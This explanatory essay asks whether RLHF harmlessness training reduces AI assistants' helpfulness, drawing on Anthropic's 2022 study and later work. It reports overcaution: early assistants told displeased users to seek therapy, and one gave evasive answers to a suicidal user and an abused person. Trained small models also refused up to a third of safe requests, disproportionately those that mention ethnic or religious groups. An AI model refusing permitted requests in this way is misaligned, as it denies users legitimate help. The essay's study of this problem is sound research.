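# Does Making an AI Assistant Harmless Make It Less Helpful? Fundamental Cost or Artefact of Training

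## How assistants are trained, and what "cost" can mean

Companies make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by taking a language model, a program that predicts text, and training it further to answer requests. They want the assistant to be useful, and they also want it not to insult people, give dangerous advice or help anyone commit a crime. A standard way to teach both is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer.

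Researchers disagree about whether training an assistant to be harmless makes it less helpful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports both "essentially no cost to performance" and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. These findings are compatible because they concern different costs. Knowing what the training does helps to distinguish them.

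### One request, from raw text to assistant

The first stage of training, pretraining, produces a model that has learned to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The model continues whatever text it is given and has no particular habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it correctly supplies George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. A model like this has probably learned that bleach and ammonia are dangerous to mix. If someone asks it which household cleaning products shouldn't be combined, it might name them, or it might add five more questions, as if continuing a quiz.

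Developers therefore begin by showing the model how to answer requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. After the further steps described below, the model became InstructGPT. Anthropic's researchers used a technique they call context distillation instead of written answers. They trained the model to behave as though a long prompt full of example conversations always came before the user's request.

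Next, a paid worker types the cleaning question into a chat window, sees two answers, and picks one. One answer names the dangerous mixtures and explains why they are dangerous, while the other declines to discuss hazardous chemicals. Anthropic's workers compared answers in two separate modes. In one, they asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they wrote requests meant to provoke bad behaviour, called red-teaming prompts, and chose the more harmful answer.

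People cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This is the preference model (many papers call it a reward model). It reads a request and an answer and returns one number. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) writes out the usual training loss, which rests on a 1952 formula for paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

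Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the answer the worker chose, and $y_l$ is the one the worker rejected. $D$ is the set of these comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The preference model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ are the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability.

If the preference model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, it predicts that people will choose that answer 88% of the time, and the loss on that comparison is about 0.13. If the two scores are tied, the loss is 0.69. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points below the rejected one, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, since adding 10 to all of them would leave the loss unchanged.

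The last stage is the reinforcement learning. The assistant, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, writes answers to many requests, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the objective as:

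$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the assistant in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the assistant itself generates the answers. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of the copy. An answer that the assistant now produces 100 times as often as the copy does adds $\log 100$, or about 4.6, weighted by how often the assistant produces it. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. The penalty is needed because a preference model only imitates human judgement, and an assistant that moves far enough from the copy will produce odd answers that score well but that no person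 would like. Developers differ in how strong they make the penalty. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.001 and saw divergences that were typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point. They suspected they could have left it out.

This formula has only one reward. Bai and colleagues trained their combined preference model on both sets of comparisons, so the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness was set by the number of comparisons of each kind and the workers' choices, rather than by anyone's principles. A measured trade-off can therefore reflect the mix of data as easily as a real conflict between the goals.

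RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert also lists instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### What an Elo point is worth

The results of comparisons between models usually appear as Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. Workers chat with two models at once and pick the better answer at each turn, and the researchers fit scores to the win rates. If model A leads model B by $\Delta$ points, people prefer A's answer with probability

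$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate, 200 points means 76%, and 400 means 91%. Because the Bradley–Terry formula has the same shape, one point of preference-model score converts to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. This conversion is only as accurate as the preference model, though. Bai and colleagues found that the Elo scores workers gave to their later models did not match the preference model's predictions.

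Helpfulness Elo and harmlessness Elo are based on workers' answers to different questions about different conversations, so a chart that plots one against the other is easy to misread. For example, a model that gains 100 points of harmlessness and loses 50 of helpfulness has not made a net gain of 50 points.

### Helpful and harmless

The two words have had a fairly settled meaning since Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. (Honesty means giving accurate information with the right degree of confidence, and it plays a smaller part in this debate.)

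Askell and colleagues describe a helpful assistant as one that clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It asks for details when it needs them and redirects a badly conceived request, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, openly or by implication. It politely refuses to help with a dangerous act like building a bomb, ideally recognizes disguised attempts to get such help, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues add that what counts as harmful varies between cultures, and with who is using the assistant and where.

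They wrote that the best behaviour "will involve a compromise between" the criteria, and that helpfulness to the user will clearly conflict with harmlessness to others when the user wants help with something harmful. But they defined a helpful assistant as one that attempts the task "as long as this isn't harmful". Under that condition, refusing to explain how to build a bomb does not make an assistant less helpful, as every such refusal otherwise would. Ouyang and colleagues, who borrowed the terms, left the condition out and said only that a helpful model should help users solve their task. Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what the words meant. The choice of definition therefore settles some of the disagreement about the trade-off before anybody trains a model.

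### Four costs under one name

What is lost by making an AI safe is usually called the "alignment tax". The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on the Alignment Forum, *aligning adds time*, which argued that a careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than a reckless one to build an advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, popularised the phrase in a 2019 talk and, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, credited Yudkowsky with the idea.

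Yudkowsky used the phrase to refer to time. Most papers now use it to mean something else, and often several things at once. Four of these meanings need to be distinguished.

**Capability loss** is a fall in performance on tasks unrelated to harm. Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" in this sense when InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score on a general set of tests before safety training minus the score afterwards. If an assistant's score on chemistry questions falls from 70% to 67%, the tax is 3 points. The result depends on which model provides the "before" score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses the pretrained model, so its figure includes the effects of all the training in between, including damage from learning to chat. *SAVeR²*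 (2026) uses a reasoning model as it was immediately before safety training, which is a fairer comparison. For RLHF, the equivalent is a helpful-only model, which has had the same training for helpfulness but none for harmlessness.

**Over-refusal** is the refusal of a harmless request. An assistant that declines the question about cleaning products may still know the chemistry. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, found that as one of them, OLMo-32B, went through successive stages of training, it refused more and more of the sensitive questions but became more accurate on those it answered. This suggests that the model refused more without losing knowledge, though its accuracy would also rise if it refused the questions it was going to get wrong.

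**Help withheld from harmful requests** is the intended result of harmlessness training, so it is a mistake to count it as damage. Suppose a test has 100 requests, ten of them from people who want to hurt somebody. A helpful-only model assists with all 100, while a second model refuses those ten and matches the first on the other 90. A rater who asks only whether users got what they wanted will report a 10% fall in helpfulness, all of which the training was meant to produce.

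**Money, computing power and time** make up the remaining cost, the one closest to Yudkowsky's original. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, gives it the most room in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Leike's division runs as follows:

- A *performance tax* is any fall in performance against an unaligned baseline. Leike would measure it by the extra computing needed to win the performance back. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.
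- A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time and payments to the people who compare answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, most of it independent of the model's size.
- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a pretrained model and having an aligned one. For GPT-3 it was about nine months. With the data and code already in place, OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three.

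This division is useful to a company deciding which trade-offs it can accept. Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. The division is less useful for studying helpfulness, because the performance tax includes both capability loss and the refusal of legitimate uses, which have different causes and probably different remedies.

Other writers group more kinds of cost under one term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists over-refusal, a stiff style and lower benchmark scores as symptoms of a single alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, so its definition assumes that the cost is unavoidable. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) seems to me closer to the evidence. The studies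 it reviews measure distinct aspects of the problem, and they call for measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

### Frontier, fundamental, artefact

We can plot every assistant that anyone could train as a dot on a chart, with harmlessness along the bottom and helpfulness up the side. If a dot has another above and to its right, an assistant better on both counts was possible. The dots with no others above and to their right form the Pareto frontier, or frontier for short. These are the best attainable combinations, where getting more of one quality means giving up some of the other.

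Researchers can only plot the models they have trained, and a line through those may lie well short of the frontier. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) traces such lines by training models with the weight on each goal set at five levels between 0.2 and 0.8. Each line shows a trade-off, but its slope describes only one training method, and the lines for different methods lie in different places. The paper reports a more favourable trade-off for its own method, while methods that aim for the most harmlessness typically give up a good deal of helpfulness.

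*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a starker trade-off in models that act through software tools. Across all the training set-ups in the study, safer models were less helpful, and the results fell close to a straight line ($R^2 = 0.77$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Training for both at once only produced another point on that line. Yet the training data included behaviour from models that scored highly on both. These models used a simple strategy of looking up the relevant information and then offering the user clear options without acting on any of them. Better combinations of safety and helpfulness were therefore possible, but the training did not reach them.

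A comparison also has to hold safety fixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the capability cost as what a model loses in reaching a stated safety target, and distinguishes this from the effort needed to reach it. Without a common target, a method can seem to have a low capability cost merely because it made the model less safe.

A trade-off is an artefact if it disappears or shrinks when the data, the labels, the training method or the size of the model changes. It is fundamental if it remains however one trains the model, given what the model can know about the request. A single experiment that raises helpfulness at the same level of harmlessness shows that at least part of the trade-off was an artefact. If new labels cut a 100-point Elo deficit in helpfulness to 30, 70 of those points were an artefact, and the other 30 are still undecided because another change might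 remove them too. Showing that a trade-off is fundamental requires an argument that also covers training methods nobody has tried. Such an argument is most promising for dual-use requests, where people with opposite purposes send the assistant the same words.

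## Anthropic's 2022 experiment and the claim of "essentially no cost"

In 2021, Askell and colleagues made Anthropic's first attempt to measure how much alignment reduces a model's performance. They used a long prompt rather than RLHF. The prompt ran to about 4,600 words and consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, accurate and useful. Two of the researchers had written it without much planning, and the assistant never refuses anything in it. The researchers then gave each model the same tests with and without the prompt. The model's parameters were identical in both cases, which made the comparison unusually clean.

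The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt made the small models significantly worse and the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by about as much in large models as in small ones. It is hard to give this loss much weight, because formatting the Lambada questions differently changed the scores far more.

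A prompt therefore reduced the performance of large models very little. The researchers warned that more intensive methods might still reduce it, and the following year Bai and colleagues tried one.

### Two datasets, one going up and one going down

In the red-teaming conversations, workers had picked the more harmful answer. The researchers reversed these choices for training, so the answer the worker had not picked counted as the better one.

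The conversation continued from whichever answer the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, which was useful for other research at Anthropic. They had also seen workers get confused and make errors when asked to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful answer. By the time they wrote the paper, they regretted the choice and advised others to have workers pick the least harmful answer instead.

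The comparisons came in three batches:

| Model that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 52B model trained to imitate the effect of the 2021 prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, usually writing 16 answers and showing the one a preference model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Successive RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

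The helpfulness data kept improving because newer, better models wrote the answers, but about 95% of the red-teaming data came from the first and weakest model. Any assistant trained on both therefore had recent, good examples of being helpful and mostly old, poor examples of being harmless.

The labels were noisy as well. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data, and the researchers screened workers on their writing but not on how well they judged answers. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only around 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

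### What happened to the models' abilities

Bai and colleagues ran RLHF on models of seven sizes and compared them with plain pretrained models of the same size on seven standard tests. Five consist of exam or trivia questions (MMLU, TriviaQA, OpenBookQA and two versions of ARC), and two involve finding the right ending to a passage (Lambada and HellaSwag). The researchers ran each test zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and few-shot, with some solved examples first.

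After alignment training, models below about 10B parameters got worse, and the paper describes their alignment taxes as "severe". The 13B and 52B models did better than the same models without it in zero-shot tests, except on TriviaQA, and about the same in few-shot tests. These larger models' results are the main evidence for "essentially no cost". The paper gives "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises what large models can do.

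The RLHF models led in the zero-shot tests, but their lead disappeared in the few-shot tests, where both models were given solved examples. A plain pretrained model may have learned an answer but fail to give it without examples that make the task clear. RLHF had probably taught the large models to recognise the task, without giving them more knowledge. Bai and colleagues point out that a truly helpful model shouldn't need the examples, so its zero-shot score should equal an unaligned model's few-shot score. Their models were "very far" from this. RLHF clearly improved the large models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but even there it closed a bit less than half the gap.

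To test programming, the researchers applied the same RLHF, which involved almost no code, to models that had already had extra training on Python code. On HumanEval, the small models again got worse and the larger ones got better. RLHF narrows the range of answers a model produces, so a model could do well on its first attempt and still find fewer correct solutions in a hundred. To check for this, the researchers compared the 52B models with and without RLHF on success within up to 100 attempts. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings and kept the best result for each model. The RLHF model stayed ahead all the way to 100 attempts.

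The RLHF model was only slightly ahead, though. An appendix adds a third model, the code model without RLHF but with a 2021-style prompt that included a couple of coding examples, and it did slightly better than the RLHF model. The coding gain therefore doesn't show that RLHF added any programming ability, since a prompt of about a page could bring out at least as much. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, although ideally an aligned assistant would write correct code anyway.

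The paper's last example is summarisation, where the evidence is narrower than the headline claim. The researchers trained preference models, which score answers, on a mixture of their own data and people's judgements of summaries. Large preference models trained on the mixture judged both kinds of answer as well as models trained on one kind. This doesn't show whether an assistant can learn to write better summaries and be harmless at the same time, because the researchers did not train one to do both.

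There was also a clear loss in predicting the text of answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The RLHF models did this worse than the code models they started from, though they were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. Bai and colleagues attribute the loss to training for a different objective. An assistant has little need to predict other people's posts, but a comparison with the pretrained model has to count the loss.

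So little else may have suffered because the assistant stayed close to its starting point. During much of the training, reward rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence between the assistant and that starting point, as would be expected if the assistant had changed little. For a small change of size $\delta$, the divergence grows as $\delta^2$ and the reward as $\delta$, so the reward grows with the square root of the divergence. The researchers wondered whether training in this range teaches new skills at all or only concentrates the model on some of the things it could already do. The second possibility would help explain why the model kept its knowledge and why a prompt could help with coding as much as training did.

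### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The same paper reports a conflict between the two goals in the preference models, before anyone had used them to train an assistant. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of red-teaming data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They measured how often each model agreed with the workers on comparisons it hadn't seen. The model trained only on helpfulness scored significantly below chance on harmlessness, and vice versa.

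A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so these models, which scored below chance, had learned something that reliably led them to the wrong answer. If somebody asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, a detailed and well-organised plan counts as the better answer in the helpfulness data but the worse one in the harmlessness data.

Preference models trained on both kinds of data did well on both, and the larger ones depended less on the exact mixture. A second experiment kept all the data and changed how much the harmlessness comparisons counted:

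$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on one kind of comparison, and $\lambda$ is the weight. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced the 13M model's accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4%, but the 52B model's by only 1.5%. Accuracy averaged over the two goals was highest at a weight of 2 or 3. Helpfulness comparisons outnumbered harmlessness comparisons by a little over two to one, so a weight of about that size roughly balanced the two.

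Bai and colleagues suggest that the preference model may first identify the type of request and then apply the standard that fits, and that large models are better at the first step. If so, much of the conflict in small preference models comes from confusing reasonable requests with harmful ones, and would shrink as models improve. However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) still finds tension in preference models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

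At an earlier stage of the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness, training for it beyond the point where their data could guide them, and had under-optimised for helpfulness.

Their evidence was the scores the assistant earned during training. On red-teaming prompts, its answers scored near the top of the range that the preference model gave to the workers' data. On ordinary requests, its answers scored in the middle of the range. The researchers say this is because harmlessness, as they had measured it, was easy to achieve. An assistant can score very well on a red-teaming prompt just by recognising the harmful request and saying something like "I can't answer that", whereas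 a helpful answer takes knowledge and skill.

More data of the same kind wouldn't have solved this, because the assistant can't learn anything better than a flat refusal if that is the least harmful answer in the dataset. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. But the workers had always steered towards the worse answer, so the assistant learned what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, had no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

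Anthropic's researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of ordinary requests in reinforcement learning. In a later run, the assistant's accuracy on harmlessness comparisons didn't seem to improve during training, and they suspected this larger share was the cause. The fix may therefore have moved the assistants along the trade-off instead of removing it.

The final model still gave some evasive answers. The paper prints its responses to a set of sensitive questions. To avoid picking flattering ones, the researchers generated 17 answers to each question and showed the one that the preference model ranked in the middle. The model answers a question about a possible HIV infection with a sensible paragraph about testing and treatment. But it apologizes for not understanding the question when someone who no longer wants to live asks what to do, and when someone asks why their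 aunt ties them to the radiator.

The researchers also built a detector that needs no harmlessness training. It compares the model's internal activity on a new request with its activity on ordinary requests and flags anything unusual. Given one red-teaming prompt and one ordinary request, the 52B model's detector picked out the red-teaming prompt about 85% of the time, or 94% after seeing ten harmful examples. A company could put such a filter in front of a helpful-only assistant without changing the assistant's training. The filter would still reduce helpfulness by rejecting harmless but unusual requests, but this loss would come from the filter's errors rather than from anything the assistant had learned.

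### The missing helpful-only score

"Essentially no cost" is a comparison with the plain pretrained model instead of the helpful-only one. If $S$ is a benchmark score, the difference the paper measured has two parts:

$$S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{pretrained}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{helpful-only}} - S_{\text{pretrained}})}_{\text{effect of helpfulness training}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{helpful-only}})}_{\text{effect of adding harmlessness}}$$

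If helpfulness training raised a zero-shot score by 5 points, because the model now understood that it should answer the question, and adding harmlessness then lowered it by 2, the paper would report a 3-point bonus. The 2-point loss would not be visible in the results. The zero-shot and few-shot scores suggest that helpfulness training did raise large models' scores, so that gain could be hiding a loss from adding harmlessness.

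Bai and colleagues trained helpful-only models and could have given them the same tests, but the benchmark results, including the task-by-task ones in the appendices, compare RLHF models only with plain ones. The paper includes helpful-only models just in the comparisons where people judged conversations. Workers who rated only helpfulness preferred them to the models trained for both goals, and workers who tried to provoke harm found it far easier to get harmful responses from them. The only comparisons with the right baseline therefore show a loss of helpfulness, which the researchers attributed partly to how they had collected the red-teaming data.

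One of those human comparisons instead favoured the model trained for both goals. The researchers hired professional writers to compose good answers, then asked workers to choose between these and the models' answers. Workers preferred the model trained for both goals to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues think this is because the writers' prompts, many of them easy, were unlike what workers usually ask. The way they selected answers may also have favoured the model trained for both goals, since for each prompt they generated 17 answers and used the one ranked in the middle by a preference model trained on both goals. I wouldn't put much weight on this result, but it shows that the helpfulness deficit depended on what people asked.

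The finding about small models also has a weakness, which the paper mentions in a footnote. Nearly all the feedback concerned answers written by 52B models, so the preference model was trained on little that resembles the output of a 13M or 200M model, and its scores for small models may be unreliable. The researchers also trained the larger models for longer, because their training was more stable. The "severe" tax on small models may therefore reflect both their size and poorly suited training.

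A more recent experiment started with models that already followed instructions, rather than a pretrained model, so gains from learning to follow instructions could not hide a loss. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the data that Anthropic had released. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. They then averaged the models' scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Training on the harmlessness data lowered Llama's average by 5.42 points and Qwen's by 1.49.

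Most of that loss was avoidable. When Kim and colleagues trained on only 5% of the harmlessness comparisons, chosen to disturb the model as little as possible, Llama lost 0.93 points and Qwen 0.13. Llama also learned the workers' preferences better than it did from the full dataset. It gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 56% of unseen harmlessness comparisons, up from 45%, compared with 54% after training on the full dataset. A random 5% also did much less damage than the full dataset, with losses of 1.08 points for Llama and 0.70 for Qwen, so a good part of the benefit came from training on less data.

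The selection is based on three warning signs. The first is that the model already strongly favours one answer in a pair. It then has little to learn if that answer is the preferred one, and otherwise training has to undo something deeply learned. The second is a large difference in length between the two answers, which makes the update bigger without making it more informative. The third is vocabulary that overlaps heavily with the general tests, which mostly made the preferences harder to learn. In one trial, Kim and colleagues divided the data into fifths by the first sign alone. Training on the riskiest fifth lowered Llama's score by 3.48 points, compared with only 0.08 for the safest.

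By the definition in the previous section, most of Llama's capability loss was an artefact of the data. The loss also wasn't specific to harmlessness, since Llama lost 0.86 points and Qwen 0.38 when trained on a selected 5% of the *helpfulness* data, about as much as they lost with the harmlessness data. The experiment is a limited test of the 2022 claim because both starting models had already had a good deal of alignment training, so neither was a helpful-only model.

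### What the harmlessness data contained

Bai and colleagues had doubts about their red-teaming data, which others could check because Anthropic published it. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the answers that counted as the more harmless of a pair. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused for a safety reason or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense, repeating the question or saying it didn't understand. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and counted as the more harmless answer only because the other one was worse.

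The requests varied just as much. Some were about violent crime, and one was about what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Training gave every comparison equal weight, regardless of how serious the request was.

*SEAL* (2024) rated 94% of the preferred answers in Anthropic's data as harmless, but that figure covers the whole dataset. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons are in the helpfulness part, which contains few harmful answers. If 43.7% of the preferred answers in the red-teaming part are harmful, they make up about 12% of all preferred answers. That is still twice the 6% that *SEAL*'s figure implies, so the two counts must also have used different criteria for harm. *SEAL* rated 90% of the rejected answers as harmless too, so a preference model had to learn harmlessness from a small difference between preferred and rejected answers.

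Chehbouni and colleagues then made the comparison that the 2022 benchmarks lacked. They took three older models without extensive safety training and trained each one twice with DPO, once on the helpfulness data alone and once on the full dataset. They tested the resulting models on XSTest, a set of requests that includes safe ones that sound dangerous. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

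| Model | Safe requests, helpful-only | Safe requests, full data | Unsafe requests, helpful-only | Unsafe requests, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The loss of helpfulness is large. The data made GPT-2 refuse three in five unsafe requests, but also a third of the safe ones. Many of these refusals were failures copied from the training data. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from GPT-2 trained on all the data, compared with 0.1% from the helpful-only version. A typical example was an apology for not understanding, which Anthropic's 52B model had also given to the person tied to the radiator. Chehbouni and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their table includes confused answers as well as deliberate refusals. All three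 models are also far smaller than Anthropic's largest, and the 2022 results suggest that small models do worst at meeting both goals.

Some of the over-refusal had nothing to do with harm. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-teaming data, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness data, so the models had probably learned to treat certain groups as a sign of danger. When the researchers removed every comparison whose prompt named a group, GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 33.7% to 23.2%. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell as well, from 61.2% to 49.2%. Removing data therefore reduced over-refusal and safety together, and better harmlessness data would be needed to reduce one without the other. (Anthropic's next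 method, Constitutional AI, changed where the harm labels came from.)

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the 2022 work. Half of them mention its trade-off or an alignment tax as a consequence of making models safe, without tracing it to the simplified goals or the poor data. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, as when someone asks how to kill a person, but they object to using that conflict to excuse an assistant that refuses a safe request because it mentions an ethnic group.

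### Can the tax be negative?

Other readers drew the opposite lesson from the same experiment. By 2024 some alignment researchers were arguing that alignment could have a negative tax, with the same properties making a system both safer and more capable. Their main example was RLHF, which makes a model's output less toxic and dangerous and also makes the model better at tasks and conversation. GPT-4 is both better aligned and far more useful than the pretrained model underneath it. All the major AI companies use RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because their products couldn't compete without it. The researchers saw this as a strategic advantage, because companies will build more powerful AI anyway and will adopt a safety technique without persuasion if it also improves the product. They accepted that individual decisions might still trade some performance for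 some safety, but claimed that a good technique makes better combinations of the two possible.

One critic replied that this credits safety with gains that come from somewhere else. Raters who get no instructions about what to value will probably reward answers that are both decent and useful, so RLHF improves both qualities. The critic expected that telling raters to ignore harm and reward only helpfulness would leave capabilities the same or improve them. This is the missing baseline again, and the human comparisons in the 2022 paper support the critic's point, since workers found the helpful-only models more helpful. The defenders conceded that it may be too simple to say a whole technique has a negative tax when a small change in how it is applied could produce misaligned behaviour. But they thought the difference between GPT-4 and its pretrained version was much too large to be explained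 by refusals or bad language.

Another critic said that "useful" and "aligned" are almost the same measurement here, since a model that doesn't follow instructions is neither. If there were a real tax, the pretrained model would usually fail to do the work but would occasionally do it very well, given the right prompt and some luck, while the RLHF model would reliably produce the work of a beginner. If RLHF had destroyed some rare ability, the pretrained model should have overtaken the RLHF model in the 2022 coding results when both had 100 attempts, but it didn't. For code at least, that is decent evidence against a large capability loss, though it doesn't measure how often an assistant refuses.

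A third objection, raised in 2022 soon after the paper came out, concerns the word "alignment". On a sceptical view, RLHF provides no significant safety and would stop working on much more capable models, so asking about its "alignment tax" is a category error. The writer who raised this thought there was still a real phenomenon to discuss, and compared it with the history of cars. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them usable. Later, safety measures began to make driving worse, and manufacturers now leave out some life-saving features because they would remove too much of what people want from a car.

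An assistant that stops insulting its users is better for nearly everyone, so a bonus is likely at the start. After that, further caution means turning down requests that some people have good reasons to make. Bai and colleagues expected something similar. Although they found evidence of a bonus and attributed part of the tension to their data, they wrote that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

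## How to measure the trade-off

To measure how much extra caution reduces helpfulness, researchers need a series of models that differ only in how much caution they have learned, and a test that distinguishes a model that refuses more from one that recognises harm better. A chart of finished assistants can't isolate this effect because the assistants also differ in other ways.

### One experiment, step by step

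A company that wants to know how much harmlessness training reduces its assistant's helpfulness should first choose one base model and one data budget for every version it trains. But if one version trains on 40,000 helpfulness comparisons and another on 20,000 helpfulness and 20,000 harmlessness comparisons, the second may be less helpful only because it saw half as much helpfulness data. If the company instead adds 20,000 harmlessness comparisons to the original 40,000, the second version has had more training, and Kim and colleagues found that a model can lose more ability simply by training on more data. Training an extra version on 20,000 helpfulness comparisons alone helps to separate these effects.

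The company also needs a helpful-only control that goes through the same steps as the other versions, with the same number of updates and penalty for moving away from the starting point. Without one, its measurement would have the same weakness as the 2022 benchmarks.

Next, the company varies one setting, such as the weight on harmlessness or the share of red-teaming data, which Bai and colleagues varied in their preference models. It trains at least one model, and preferably two or three, at each of five or six levels, because training runs with identical settings can still produce slightly different assistants. To compare two methods, such as old and new harm labels, it trains a whole series with each and keeps everything else the same.

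It then tests every version on matched prompts, pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. The pairs should be hard to tell apart, such as a request from someone who wants to poison a neighbour and one from someone who wants to know which garden plants would poison a dog, because distinguishing obviously different requests shows little about a model. Raters record whether the assistant refused and, as a separate score, how good its answer was if it didn't. Their instructions have to stay the same throughout, since telling raters to penalise evasiveness can change the scores even when the models haven't changed. Tests of general ability should also be separate, so that nobody mistakes over-refusal for capability loss.

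Finally, the company plots all the versions, with the share of harmful requests refused on the horizontal axis and the share of harmless requests answered on the vertical axis, and draws a curve through the versions trained on each set of labels. If the curve for the new labels lies above the curve for the old ones, the new labels let the assistant answer more harmless requests at the same level of safety. The vertical gap at the company's desired level of safety is the part of the lost helpfulness that the old labels caused. If the curves cross, which labels are better depends on how safe the assistant has to be.

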